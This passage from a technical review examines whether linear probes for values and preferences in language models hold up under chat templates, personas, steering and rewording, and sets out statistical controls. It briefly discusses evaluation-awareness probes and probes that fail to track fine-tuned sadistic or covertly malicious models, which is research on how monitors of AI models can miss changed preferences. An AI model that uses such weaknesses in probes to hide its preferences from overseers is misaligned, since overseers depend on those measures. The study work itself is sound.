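A stronger test, based on Maczan's steering experiment, would be to add a direction for the assistant's manner to the model without the template and see whether its value choices return to what they were with the template. The choices would be better evidence than the probe's score. Adding α times a direction d changes the score at that layer by αw·d, where w is the probe's direction, whatever the model favours, so the score could recover only because d and w overlap.

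The closest evidence suggests that values can be steadier than other behaviour. Minder and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to begin the assistant's turn with a special token, then replaced it with the ordinary word "assistant" during testing. The models became much more willing to comply with harmful requests, but their choices in moral dilemmas and on a test of the intended values barely changed. The researchers changed only one role marker rather than removing the whole template, and they measured values from answer probabilities rather than with a probe. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a template that changes disclaimers or refusals also changes values.

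Without a chat template, a model might also produce many characters instead of one. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) compared metaphors for time written with and without templates. Most of those written with templates made time a river or a weaver, while those written without them also made it a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. If values vary in the same way, a single score taken before the reply could be an average that fits none of the characters. Scoring tokens within many sampled replies would show whether the scores form separate clusters.

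Researchers can avoid part of the dispute by stating whose values the probe should measure. Von Klinski and colleagues do this for truth by defining a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently states when it has no incentive to lie. They count any departure from that belief as a lie, even in role-play. Researchers could likewise define a value probe's target as the choices the assistant makes with the chat template. A different score without the template would then count as an error, even if the model had switched to another character.

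## Probes checked against deliberate changes of preference

Testers who cannot look up a model's preferences can still change them on purpose. If an instruction makes the model like tasks about cheese, a preference probe should give those tasks higher scores than before, while a probe that only detects the topic should not. Gilg and colleagues have run the most thorough tests of this kind, on their probes for Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B.

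### From choices to utilities

The utilities behind these probes come from prompts in which the model had to choose between two tasks, labelled Task A and Task B, name its choice and complete it. The tasks included real user requests, competition mathematics, harmful requests and requests that set one value against another. Mazeika and colleagues, who developed the method, had instead asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer. In the task version, the model acts on its choice by doing the task. But the utilities cover only tasks, so they measure how much a model likes writing about family, for example, not how much it values family.

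To turn choices into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each option as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fitting finds the values of μ and σ that best match the observed choices, and μ becomes the target for the probe. An earlier report on the same project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives a simpler version, Φ(μₓ − μᵧ). With that version, a gap of 0.5 between two tasks means the model picks the better one 69 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 means 98 per cent.

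A pool of 6,000 tasks contains about 18 million pairs, too many to ask about, so an algorithm picks the most informative comparisons, mainly between tasks that have similar utilities and few comparisons so far. Because models often choose by position in close comparisons, Gilg and colleagues randomised which task came first. Position can still add noise and shrink the gaps between utilities, but it cannot systematically favour any task. The noise seems tolerable, because in the earlier report, with about 15 comparisons per task, utilities from three repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

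### One task at a time

Gilg and colleagues gave the model each task alone, rather than in pairs, as an ordinary user message. They applied the ridge probe at the end-of-turn token in Gemma and at the last token before the reply in Qwen, where that position worked slightly better. A probe fitted this way cannot have learned to predict the next answer letter, the fault that Gao and colleagues found in directions built from multiple-choice answers.

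These are the correlations between the probe's scores and the utilities:

| Tasks scored | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | 0.867 | 0.943 |
| Topics absent from the fitting set | 0.834 | 0.872 |

A text-encoder baseline did worse in both models, and the gap was larger on unseen topics. But high correlations don't show that the probe detects preference. In the earlier report, a probe on the base version of Gemma still reached a correlation of 0.63 on unseen topics. Descriptive features of a task, such as whether it is harmful, may therefore predict some of its utility. Changing the preference while keeping the task fixed is a better test, because the descriptive features should stay the same.

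### Cheese, mathematics and biographies

The simplest change was an instruction such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". Gemma's template has no system role, so the instruction went into the user's message, before the task. The earlier report used eight such topics, with six new tasks for each. For every task, it compared the change in how often the model chose the task with the change in the probe's score. The two changes correlated at about 0.95 on tasks about the topic in the instruction, and at 0.65 across all tasks. The higher figure is a little inflated because half of the instructions push preferences up and half push them down, so a probe that got only the direction right would already correlate well.

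The instructions changed the model's choices broadly. Utilities refitted under these instructions correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones. The original probe, applied to the new activations, predicted the new utilities at 0.63.

Harder versions of the test set two preferences against each other. Gemma likes mathematics, so a maths problem about cheese is a difficult case when the model has been told to hate cheese. Changes in the probe's score still correlated with changes in the model's choices at 0.86. In another version, one instruction praised cheese and called mathematics tedious, while the other did the reverse, and the correlation was 0.88. Both instructions mention both subjects, so a probe that responded only to mentions of cheese would have failed.

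In the smallest change, one sentence in a ten-sentence biography expressed either fascination or boredom with a subject. Gilg and colleagues compared the two versions using a probe fitted without any such instructions. The probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

### The evil persona

A persona can change preferences without naming the tasks it affects. Gilg and colleagues wrote one called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. They applied the probe to harmful requests and to harmless rewrites of the same requests. In Gemma, the harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the ordinary assistant persona, but 1.15 higher under Damien Kross. The text-encoder baseline still scored the harmful requests lower under Damien Kross, so recognising harmful text is not enough to produce the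 reversal.

The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the researchers put the text in the assistant's turn and applied the probe at the end of that turn. At the end of the user's message, where they had fitted the Gemma probe, the difference shrank towards zero but stayed negative. The same happened in Qwen at both positions. The evil persona's choices run against the assistant's, and the earlier report found that harmful requests were by far its favourite topic, so in most conditions the probe's scores shifted only part of the way towards the persona's preferences.

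A smaller difference alone is weak evidence that a probe tracks changes of preference. Another persona, Aura, which claims to have inner experience but has no particular preference for harm, also shrank the difference without reversing it. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any long persona description to the prompt.

### Transfer between personas

In the first abstract of their study, Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas". In the latest version, they claim only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas they tested, which fits the evidence better.

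They fitted separate probes to the assistant and to each of six personas in Gemma, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian, then tested every probe on every other persona. A fair baseline is the correlation between the two personas' utilities, since a probe that still tracked the original persona's utilities could score roughly that high. Every probe exceeded this baseline, and the average correlation with the new persona's utilities was about 0.44.

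Among the pairs that did not involve the assistant, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.43 with the preferences of the persona being tested, but at 0.67 with those of the persona on which the probe had been fitted. A probe fitted to the mathematician and applied to the slacker would thus, on average, produce a ranking closer to the mathematician's than to the slacker's. With the number of tasks fixed at 2,000, fitting the probe to four personas instead of one raised average transfer from 0.49 to 0.71.

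Probes barely transferred between personas when training, rather than a prompt alone, created one of them. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist. Predictions from a probe fitted to the assistant correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and those from a probe fitted to the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the assistant's. A probe both fitted and tested on the sadist reached 0.71, so the fine-tuned model's activations contained information about its preferences.

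This comparison changes the model as well as the method, because the transfer figures for prompted personas come from Gemma. A smaller experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gave better results. The probe beat the baseline for all eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned, including a covertly malicious one. That character's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the original model's and at 0.25 with the probe's predictions. However, these figures use the best layer for each character. The probe can still work after fine-tuning, but a tester cannot count on it.

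### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the activations of the other's. In Gemma, the probability of choosing a given task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99, depending on which way they steered. The effect was similar under every prompted persona.

The experiment also tests whether the direction merely makes the model more obedient to the persona prompt. If it did, steering the evil persona should have favoured the harmful task no matter which task the researchers steered. Instead, the model chose whichever task they had steered upwards, including harmless ones. Moving the persona description to an earlier message barely weakened the effect, and choice probabilities still ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

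The earlier report, which took its direction from layer 31, had found a shift of only about 17 percentage points on pairs where the model had no firm preference. Later tests found the strongest steering effects between layers 17 and 26, so the choice of layer may explain much of the improvement. The probe is most accurate at later layers, so choosing a layer by accuracy would have missed those where steering works best. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they extended the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory.

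Qwen showed no comparable effect. At the layer where its probe was most accurate, with a correlation of 0.946, steering moved choices by only 0.06. None of the other five layers did better, and much stronger steering raised the effect to at most 0.17, with no steady trend. The test used only ten pairs of tasks. Qwen is also a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a selection of its sub-networks, and other researchers have found such models harder to steer with a single direction. Qwen may still use the information its probe detects, but the evidence that a model uses this information comes mainly from Gemma.

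### Several directions predict preferences

Even in Gemma, directions other than the probe direction carry preferences. The directions that remain after removing it fail on unseen topics, but the first of them predicted the utilities of prompted personas almost as well as the original (median correlation 0.55, compared with 0.58). The second did reasonably well for personas with positive interests (about 0.50) but badly for those that inverted the usual preferences (about 0.16). Testing only personas with positive interests could easily have made it look like a general preference probe.

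The model can also choose without the original direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed it from every token's activation, 98 to 99 per cent of the choices stayed the same. This is compatible with the steering result, since pushing hard along one direction can change an answer that many other directions normally help determine.

The control result is puzzling because removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving between 75 and 97 per cent intact. Gilg and colleagues suggest that removing random directions disrupts parts of the activation that the choice depends on. Or the random directions may have overlapped more with large entries in the activations, so that removing them took away more. Reporting how much each removal subtracted would help to decide between these explanations.

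The direction also depends on the tasks used to fit it. Gilg and colleagues dropped each of the five data sources in turn, then refitted both the utilities and the probe:

| Source dropped | Correlation with original utilities | Cosine with original probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (BailBench) | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| Value conflicts (STRESS-TEST) | 0.974 | 0.801 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.945 | 0.830 |
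| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| Instructions (Alpaca) | 0.931 | 0.705 |

The lowest cosine, 0.705, corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The probes for different personas transferred to some extent even though their average cosine was only 0.09, so a 45-degree change in direction may not matter much. Correlating the old and new probes' scores on the same tasks would show whether it does.

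### What the study tested on wording and format

Gilg and colleagues do not test the probe on paraphrases of the same tasks or compare its scores across answer formats, in either the main experiments or the appendices. They do run several related checks.

One experiment tested whether the effect depends on how the tasks are labelled. The researchers ran a choice prompt, saved the activation at the end-of-turn token, and pasted it into a prompt with the same two tasks in the opposite order. In a sample where this worked especially well, it flipped 84 per cent of the choices. When they renamed Task A and Task B as Task 1 and Task 2 in the receiving prompt, it still flipped 75 per cent. When they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones, the rate fell to 31 per cent. The activation therefore seems to encode which task is preferred, and some information about its position, in a form that hardly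 depends on the label. However, the experiment transferred whole activations between choice prompts, while the probe uses one direction and prompts with a single task.

The earlier report also steered the model while it rated tasks in three response formats. Adding the direction at the token that opens the model's reply had a clear effect in two of them. Adding it at the task tokens had no noticeable effect, although that is where steering works in pairwise choices. Where the direction acts may therefore depend on the answer format. This experiment used the older, weaker steering method and is worth repeating with the better layers.

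Researchers have tested utilities against rewording more than they have tested probes. Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, asked three models which of two demographic groups should benefit from a policy, using three wordings and both orders. The ranking of the groups correlated at about 0.71 with a ranking based on indirect descriptions of them. Sainath then fitted a ridge direction to activations from neutral sentences about the groups, such as one about a person walking to a shop. This direction predicted the utilities of held-out groups with an R² of up to 0.89.

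That direction overlapped with a gender direction (cosines of 0.37 to 0.50), so it may partly detect who a sentence is about. Changing the models' preferences and checking whether the scores changed with them could have separated the two explanations, but Sainath did not do this.

A tester could easily combine such a test with paraphrases by writing each cheese task in five ways and scoring every version under the instructions "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese". A good probe's scores should differ much more between the two instructions than among the five versions.

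### One axis for "good" and "true"

A probe can follow changes of preference and still mix preference with something else. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) argue that language models represent how good or bad something seems (valence) and agreement that a claim is true (assent) largely along one direction, which they call the valence-assent axis.

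They gave models statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option" and asked for either a letter (A for support, B for oppose) or a rating from 0 to 9. For each format, they used principal component analysis, which needs no labels, to find the direction along which the last-token activations varied most. In Qwen2.5-14B, the directions from the two formats correlated at 0.761. Across eight models, the correlation ranged from 0.703 to 0.852.

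This is one of the few direct comparisons of a value direction across answer formats, and it suggests that much of the direction is the same in both. But Lu and colleagues chose each model's layer largely for its high similarity between formats, which inflates the figures. They also never swapped the answer letters, so A always meant support. The letters can't fully explain the results, because the direction also steered judgements of headline sentiment, where the answers were M and N.

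The evidence on truth comes from simple claims about alphabetical order, which the model had to call right or wrong. Lu and colleagues found the main direction for these answers too. Scores along it correlated at 0.995 with scores along the value direction, although the directions correlated at only 0.640. Scores are usually the better guide to whether two directions detect the same thing, but the activations here probably fall into two groups, one for each answer, and any two directions that separate the groups will give highly correlated scores. The result therefore shows that the value direction separates "right" from "wrong" answers, but not that goodness and truth share a representation.

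The axis also seems to follow what the model affirms rather than what is true. In Qwen2.5-3B, it predicted the model's own answers about letter order with an AUROC of 0.999, but the correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.719.

A value probe fitted to a model's agreement with claims like "Family matters a great deal" might detect only agreement, rather than how much the model values family. It would then also give a high score when the model agrees that "Family is overrated". Including both kinds of statement in the fitting set would expose the problem, as reversed items do in a questionnaire.

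Gilg and colleagues fitted their preference probe only to choices between tasks, yet in Gemma it also scored true claims 1.9 standard deviations above false ones. When they told the model to play a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84. Perhaps the assistant prefers true statements and the liar prefers false ones, but the probe could equally be detecting what the current character would assert. Testing it on claims that are true but unwelcome would help to separate these explanations.

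### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found reversals of the same kind and treated them as a warning. They put yes-or-no questions to Gemma-3-27B, supplied each answer in turn, and fitted a probe at the answer word to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They summarised the results with a margin:

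margin = Σ [score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer]

A negative margin means that the probe mostly prefers the wrong answers.

In a warm-up experiment, a user told the model to answer everything the wrong way round because it was "opposite day". After a few examples, the factuality probe's margin turned negative, and a probe for ethical answers also reversed. Such probes might have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the data used to fit the factuality probe. The new probe kept working under the opposite-day instruction.

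It still failed in longer conversations. In one, the model appeared to argue that it was conscious. In another, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts was still 95 per cent.

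Several variations suggest that the reversal comes from the role the model plays, which is why Lampinen and colleagues favour this explanation over a real change of belief. Replaying a conversation written by a different model still produced the reversal. In a scripted debate between two language models about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a language model that gains consciousness. The researchers tested few conversations, and they tested the ethics probe only on opposite day, without the corrected fitting set, so the study provides little direct evidence about values.

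The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction just before the answer. Steering with it made the model say "yes" more often in an empty conversation but "no" more often after the chakra conversation. The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal. Gilg and colleagues showed that their direction keeps working under different personas, but did not test it after a long conversation like these.

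### Whose preference the probe should follow

A truth probe is unreliable if its output changes with the character the model plays, because the character doesn't change facts such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. Preferences can differ between characters, so whether the preference probe's reversal under the evil persona counts as a success depends on whether it is meant to detect the persona's preferences or the model's own.

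If values belong to personas, Damien Kross prefers harmful tasks and the assistant does not, and a probe that gave both the same score would be wrong about one of them. If a value is instead a lasting state or disposition of the whole model, a paragraph of role-play should not reverse it. A probe whose scores did reverse would then be detecting what the current role favours, and a developer who wanted to know the model's lasting preferences would need a different measure. The earlier report considers a similar possibility for base models, which may learn to represent what a character values because this helps them predict the character's words.

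Gilg and colleagues looked for an assistant-like component that stays constant in the probes' scores across personas. They took the part of each probe's predictions that neither the tested persona's preferences nor the original persona's could explain, and compared it with the other personas' preferences. It resembled the assistant's preferences no more than those of several other personas, and was closest to the mathematician's. This is evidence against such a component in these scores, though a different probe might still find one.

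The choice of account also affects how well the text-encoder baseline performs. Under the evil persona, it still scored harmful requests below harmless ones. Someone looking for a lasting aversion to harm could take that as correct, even though the encoder has no access to Gemma's activations. Tests with persona prompts therefore cannot distinguish a good probe of lasting values from a classifier of harmful text. That would require a lasting change of preference, such as one produced by training. The fine-tuned sadist comes closest to such a test, and the assistant's probe did not track its change of preference. However, Gilg and colleagues also gave the model a sadistic persona prompt when they measured its preferences.

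## Statistical controls needed before claiming stability

A probe with all its weights set to zero is perfectly stable but detects nothing. The first controls therefore test whether a probe detects anything in the model. Later controls test whether its apparent stability comes from the experiment's design or from a sample too small to reveal a change.

### Shuffled labels and selectivity

A flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising each item's label and using the activation only to recognise the item. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity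 is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The non-linear probe and the first layer give slightly higher accuracy, but the linear probe and the second layer give higher selectivity because they make memorising harder.

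The tester can fit a control probe for values by giving each item a random label that applies to all its wordings and formats. If no test item appears in the fitting set, memorising labels cannot help, and the control probe's AUROC should be about 0.5. A much higher figure would suggest that versions of the same item are on both sides of the split. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used a similar control on small models trained on sequence tasks, moving each sequence's labels as a block. On a task where guessing gives 50 per cent, the control probes averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real ones exceeded 99.9 per cent.

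A probe can also score well by detecting the format if one format has more positive labels than another. Shuffling the labels within each format preserves those proportions, so a control probe trained on the shuffled labels can exploit the format too, and only the real probe's advantage over it counts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for a similar problem. Its probes predicted which activations from a chain of reasoning would let a model recover the answer, which happened more often with activations from early in the chain. Compared with controls whose labels were shuffled within each position, the real probes had a mean AUROC advantage of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

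Low selectivity is not conclusive evidence against a probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets labels by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, so it looked like the least selective method in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's control assumes that success on random tags comes from the probe alone, but random tags are also easier to learn when the model represents word identity clearly.

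### Randomly initialised networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time found regions that predicted social emotions, because they included no correction for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns of similar errors in research on neural networks and proposes a test. The tester applies the same probing procedure to the trained model and to B copies with random weights, then calculates

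p = (1 + m) / (B + 1)

where m is the number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained model. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 0.048.

The first demonstration fitted probes for positive and negative film reviews to BERT, an older language model, and to 100 random copies of it. The probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not significantly outperform those on the random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly outperformed those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

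A third test predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m. The model's token vectors gave an R² of about 0.45 before the first layer. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

A probe can succeed on a network with random weights because the activations still carry information about the input words. For example, a probe for security could succeed by detecting "safe" and "secure". If a probe does no better on the trained model than on a random network, the trained model's activations may still contain the information, but the comparison gives no evidence that training made it easier to extract.

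The tester should run the whole stability experiment, including the paraphrases, on copies of the model with random weights. If a paraphrase keeps most of the original's words, a probe on a random network may score the two nearly the same. Equal stability in the trained model would then be weak evidence of a stable value.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists reinitialising one block of layers and randomly rotating the activations as alternatives to randomising a whole model, and both take less compute. Rotation doesn't work as a control for a refitted ridge probe, because the probe's weights rotate with the activations and every score stays the same.

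### Text baselines and random directions

A probe may also do no better than a simple text classifier. Noël fitted a classifier to word counts on the evaluation-awareness test set mentioned earlier. It used 725 word features and reached an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone and about 0.515 for shuffled labels. Words such as "choice" and "would" indicated test questions, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary requests. A high probe score on this set is therefore weak evidence that a model represents that it is being tested.

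Value probes are usually compared with a text-encoder baseline. The preference probe of Gilg and colleagues beat this baseline by a wider margin on unseen topics than on familiar ones. The baseline should use the same fitting items and splits as the probe. The tester should also measure the baseline's stability under rewording, because text encoders tend to represent paraphrases similarly. If the baseline is as stable as the probe, the probe needs some other advantage, such as tracking a deliberate change in the model's preferences.

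A score is easier to judge with a ceiling as well as a floor. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, asked 37 language models to answer questionnaires in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The best model scored 0.81 for similarity to the human data, while a statistical model fitted to other employees' answers, with no language model, scored 0.82. The real answers of the same employees scored 0.89. For a preference probe, a sensible ceiling is the agreement between utilities from repeated runs.

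Random directions provide a baseline for steering and for comparing probe directions. A steering control must have the same length as the real direction, because a longer vector can disrupt the model whatever its direction. Didenko and colleagues note that the cosine similarity between random directions in d dimensions has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine of 0.1 would therefore be far above chance but much too small to show that two probes give similar scores.

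Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so evenly drawn random directions can be too easy to beat. Noël's main control keeps the real activations and flips the sign of each item's difference at random:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), with each sᵢ equal to +1 or −1

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of item i. The flips remove the contrast that the direction was meant to capture. The resulting directions are the uninformative ones mentioned earlier, and in eight comparisons they reached 70 to 116 per cent of the published evaluation-awareness scores.

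### Keeping versions of an item together

Suppose a study has 200 items in six wordings, and the tester randomly assigns 20 per cent of the 1,200 readings to the test set. A test reading has no counterpart in the fitting set only if the item's other five wordings also land in the test set, and the chance of that is about 0.2⁵, or 0.03 per cent. The probe has therefore been fitted to other wordings of almost every test item, so its success across wordings could come from features specific to those items.

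The grouped split that begins the transfer procedure prevents this. Near-copies such as "How important is family?" and "How important are your relatives?" also belong in the same group. Grouping lowered the AUROC of Noël's word-count classifier only from 0.994 to 0.993, but just 5 of those 400 prompts repeated another prompt's text. In a paraphrase study every item has several versions, so the effect could be far larger.

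Grouping items does not test transfer to a new format, which requires leaving out a whole format as well.

| | Format in the fitting set | Format left out |
|---|---|---|
| Item in the fitting set | Memorising could explain success | Recognising the item could explain success |
| Item held out | Success shows generalisation to new items | Success shows generalisation to new items in a new format |

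Only the lower right cell supports a claim about unseen formats. Devbunova's paired probe succeeded in the lower left cell. Comparing the two lower cells shows how much the change of format reduces the probe's performance, if both cells contain the same items. The tester must also calculate any centring or scaling from the fitting set alone, unless the claim explicitly allows recalibration in the new format.

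### Choosing the layer and token in advance

A model with 60 layers and four plausible token positions has 240 possible probes, and some will do well by luck. With 60 test items and two equally common classes, the accuracy of a probe at chance level has a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. The best of ten independent probes at chance level will score about 60 per cent on average. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so testing 60 layers is equivalent to making fewer than 60 independent tests. Noël estimated the effective number of independent tests at between 4 and 45 in 15 models.

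Didenko and colleagues fitted probes for cultural values to 60 items per value axis. They picked the layer with the highest cross-validated accuracy and reported that same accuracy, which is therefore biased upwards. They acknowledge this bias, but they report no significance tests against a baseline that always guesses the more common answer.

Selection can also hide instability. In the medical study, choosing the best layer separately for each style made the probe look more stable than it was.

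The simplest remedy is to choose the layer and token on the fitting set and keep them fixed. If the tester searches for the best layer on the test data, they need to run the same search for the control. Noël estimated that searching over layers accounted for 30 per cent of the typical model's score in one published study of evaluation awareness. Subtracting this lowered the correlation between score and model size only from 0.600 to 0.561, so the main result held.

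The location of the best layer can be much less certain than its score. When Noël resampled the test items for another study, the best layer typically ranged over 26 per cent of the model's depth, and in one case over 83 per cent. A claim that a value "appears at layer 31" therefore needs to include a range of layers. Noël also tried 12 implementations that all fitted one published description but differed in details such as which tokens to exclude from an average. These differences accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance in scores, more than any other single component.

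### Counting items instead of readings

Six wordings of one item are not six independent observations. If n items have k readings each, and readings of the same item have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 200 items, six wordings of each and a correlation of 0.8 between readings of the same item, the effective sample size is 1,200 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 1,200 / 5 = 240. Treating the 1,200 readings as independent would make the standard error of their average too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Adding items increases the effective sample size much more than adding wordings, which can't raise it above 200 / 0.8 = 250.

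In an extreme example from questionnaires, Didenko and colleagues collected between 6,338 and 11,200 usable answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same scenario were nearly identical, so the median effective sample size was 227, about the number of scenarios.

To get a valid interval, the tester can resample items with replacement, keep all the readings of each chosen item, and recalculate the result, repeating the whole process a few thousand times. If several items come from one template, it is safer to resample templates. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) grouped its 262 original and paraphrased dilemmas into families in this way. It also limits its claim of robustness to the rewrites it tested, since resampling cannot show whether a result holds for other kinds of rewording.

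The figure of 240 applies to an average over all readings. When the tester compares two wordings of the same items, the correlation makes the estimated shift more precise, because differences between items cancel. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the mean shift is √(2 × 0.2 / 200), or 0.045. Treating the two wordings as unrelated samples would give 0.10, and the tester could miss a real shift. Resampling whole items accounts for the correlation correctly in both the average and the comparison.

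### A noise floor for the probe

Running the same prompt again yields almost the same activations, since random sampling begins only when the model generates its reply. Repeated probe readings at the end of the prompt will therefore agree almost perfectly, but this agreement is not evidence that the probe is reliable.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, uses simulated ratings of short texts to show that agreement between repeated runs can overstate reliability. Repeated runs with the same prompt and model agreed at 0.91 to 0.94. Once differences between prompts and between models counted as error, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74 for ranking the texts and 0.67 for estimating their levels.

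The opposite mistake is to treat a tiny difference between wordings as important because it exceeds the difference between repeated runs, which is almost zero. A probe has other sources of error. Its weights depend on which items were in the fitting set, and the labels depend on which choices the model happened to make. To measure both, the tester can:

1. resample the fitting items and the model's choices, then refit the utilities and the probe;
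2. repeat this many times and score the same held-out items, in their original wording, with every refitted probe;
3. compare the agreement between refitted probes with one frozen probe's agreement between wordings.

Suppose that probes refitted on new samples produce scores that correlate at 0.95. If a frozen probe's scores correlate at 0.96 between wordings, rewording changes the ranking no more than refitting does. A correlation of 0.80 between wordings would suggest that rewording has a real effect. Didenko and colleagues used a similar baseline for their questionnaire. They randomly split each model's repeated answers in one condition into two groups, then compared the gap between the groups with the gap between languages.

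### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant difference between wordings does not show that a probe is stable, because a small or noisy study may miss a large change. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal. Almost all of the articles that concluded there was no effect did so because a result was non-significant.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first sets a margin, the largest shift that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a shift above the margin and a shift below its negative. With each test at the 5 per cent level, this amounts to checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. These invented results use a margin of 0.2 standard deviations of the probe's scores:

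| 90% interval for the mean shift | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 to 0.14 | No | Yes |
| −0.15 to 0.31 | No | No |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.15 to 0.35 | Yes | No |

An ordinary significance test gives the same result for the first two rows, but only the first supports a claim of stability. In the second, the probe might be stable or might shift by 0.3. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, provides a real example of the third row. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but it was at most 4.8 percentage points, and their performance passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

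The margin largely determines what a pass means. *GENIE* (2026), which measures the novelty of texts, also used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations to test whether paraphrasing changed its scores. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect, but this gives small studies wide margins and makes their claims of equivalence weak. For a preference probe, it is better to base the margin on how far scores move when the stated preference is deliberately changed. If "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese" move the scores of cheese tasks two standard deviations apart, a margin of 0.2 limits the mean effect of rewording to a tenth of that difference.

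Lakens also gives a formula for sample size. If the true shift is zero and the two wordings correlate at 0.8, about 86 items give an 80 per cent chance of passing with a margin of 0.2. If they correlate at 0.5, the test needs about 215 items. Here too, extra readings of the same items cannot replace extra items.

A probe can pass a test of the average shift even when individual scores change a lot. If rewording raises half of the scores by one standard deviation and lowers the other half by the same amount, the mean shift is zero. *Say It Another Way* (2025) found that paraphrasing changed many individual predictions on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but in both directions, so the paired tests often showed no significant shift. A claim about individual items therefore needs its own criterion, such as a correlation between wordings whose confidence interval lies above 0.9, or a maximum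 share of classifications that may flip.

### Dividing the variance

Equivalence tests compare conditions in pairs. With several formats, it is more informative to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of psychometrics. Suppose a tester scores many items in several formats, with several wordings in each, and finds these invented shares of the variance:

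| Source | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.60 | Some items score higher than others in every format |
| Format | 0.20 | A format raises or lowers all items together |
| Item by format | 0.12 | A format changes the order of the items |
| Residual | 0.08 | Wording and everything else |

The format share counts as error for levels but not for order. With one reading in each of k formats, the two reliabilities are

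order = 0.60 / (0.60 + (0.12 + 0.08)/k)

level = 0.60 / (0.60 + (0.20 + 0.12 + 0.08)/k)

The two coefficients are 0.75 and 0.60 for one format, and rise to 0.92 and 0.86 for the average of four formats. Averaging six wordings within a single format would raise them only to 0.82 and 0.64, even if the whole residual came from wording.

The figure of 0.92 applies to the average of four readings, so it does not show that the probe is stable in any one format. On multiple-choice prompts alone, the probe's reliability for order is still 0.75. Averaging compensates for instability without making the individual readings more stable, so a report that gives only the averaged figure could easily mislead.

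Real measurements can be less reliable than this example. *Measured or Real?* (2026) estimated how hard each of 2,365 science questions was for a given model. The reliability of these estimates was at most 0.65 with a single prompt configuration. Averaging over 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that performed above chance.

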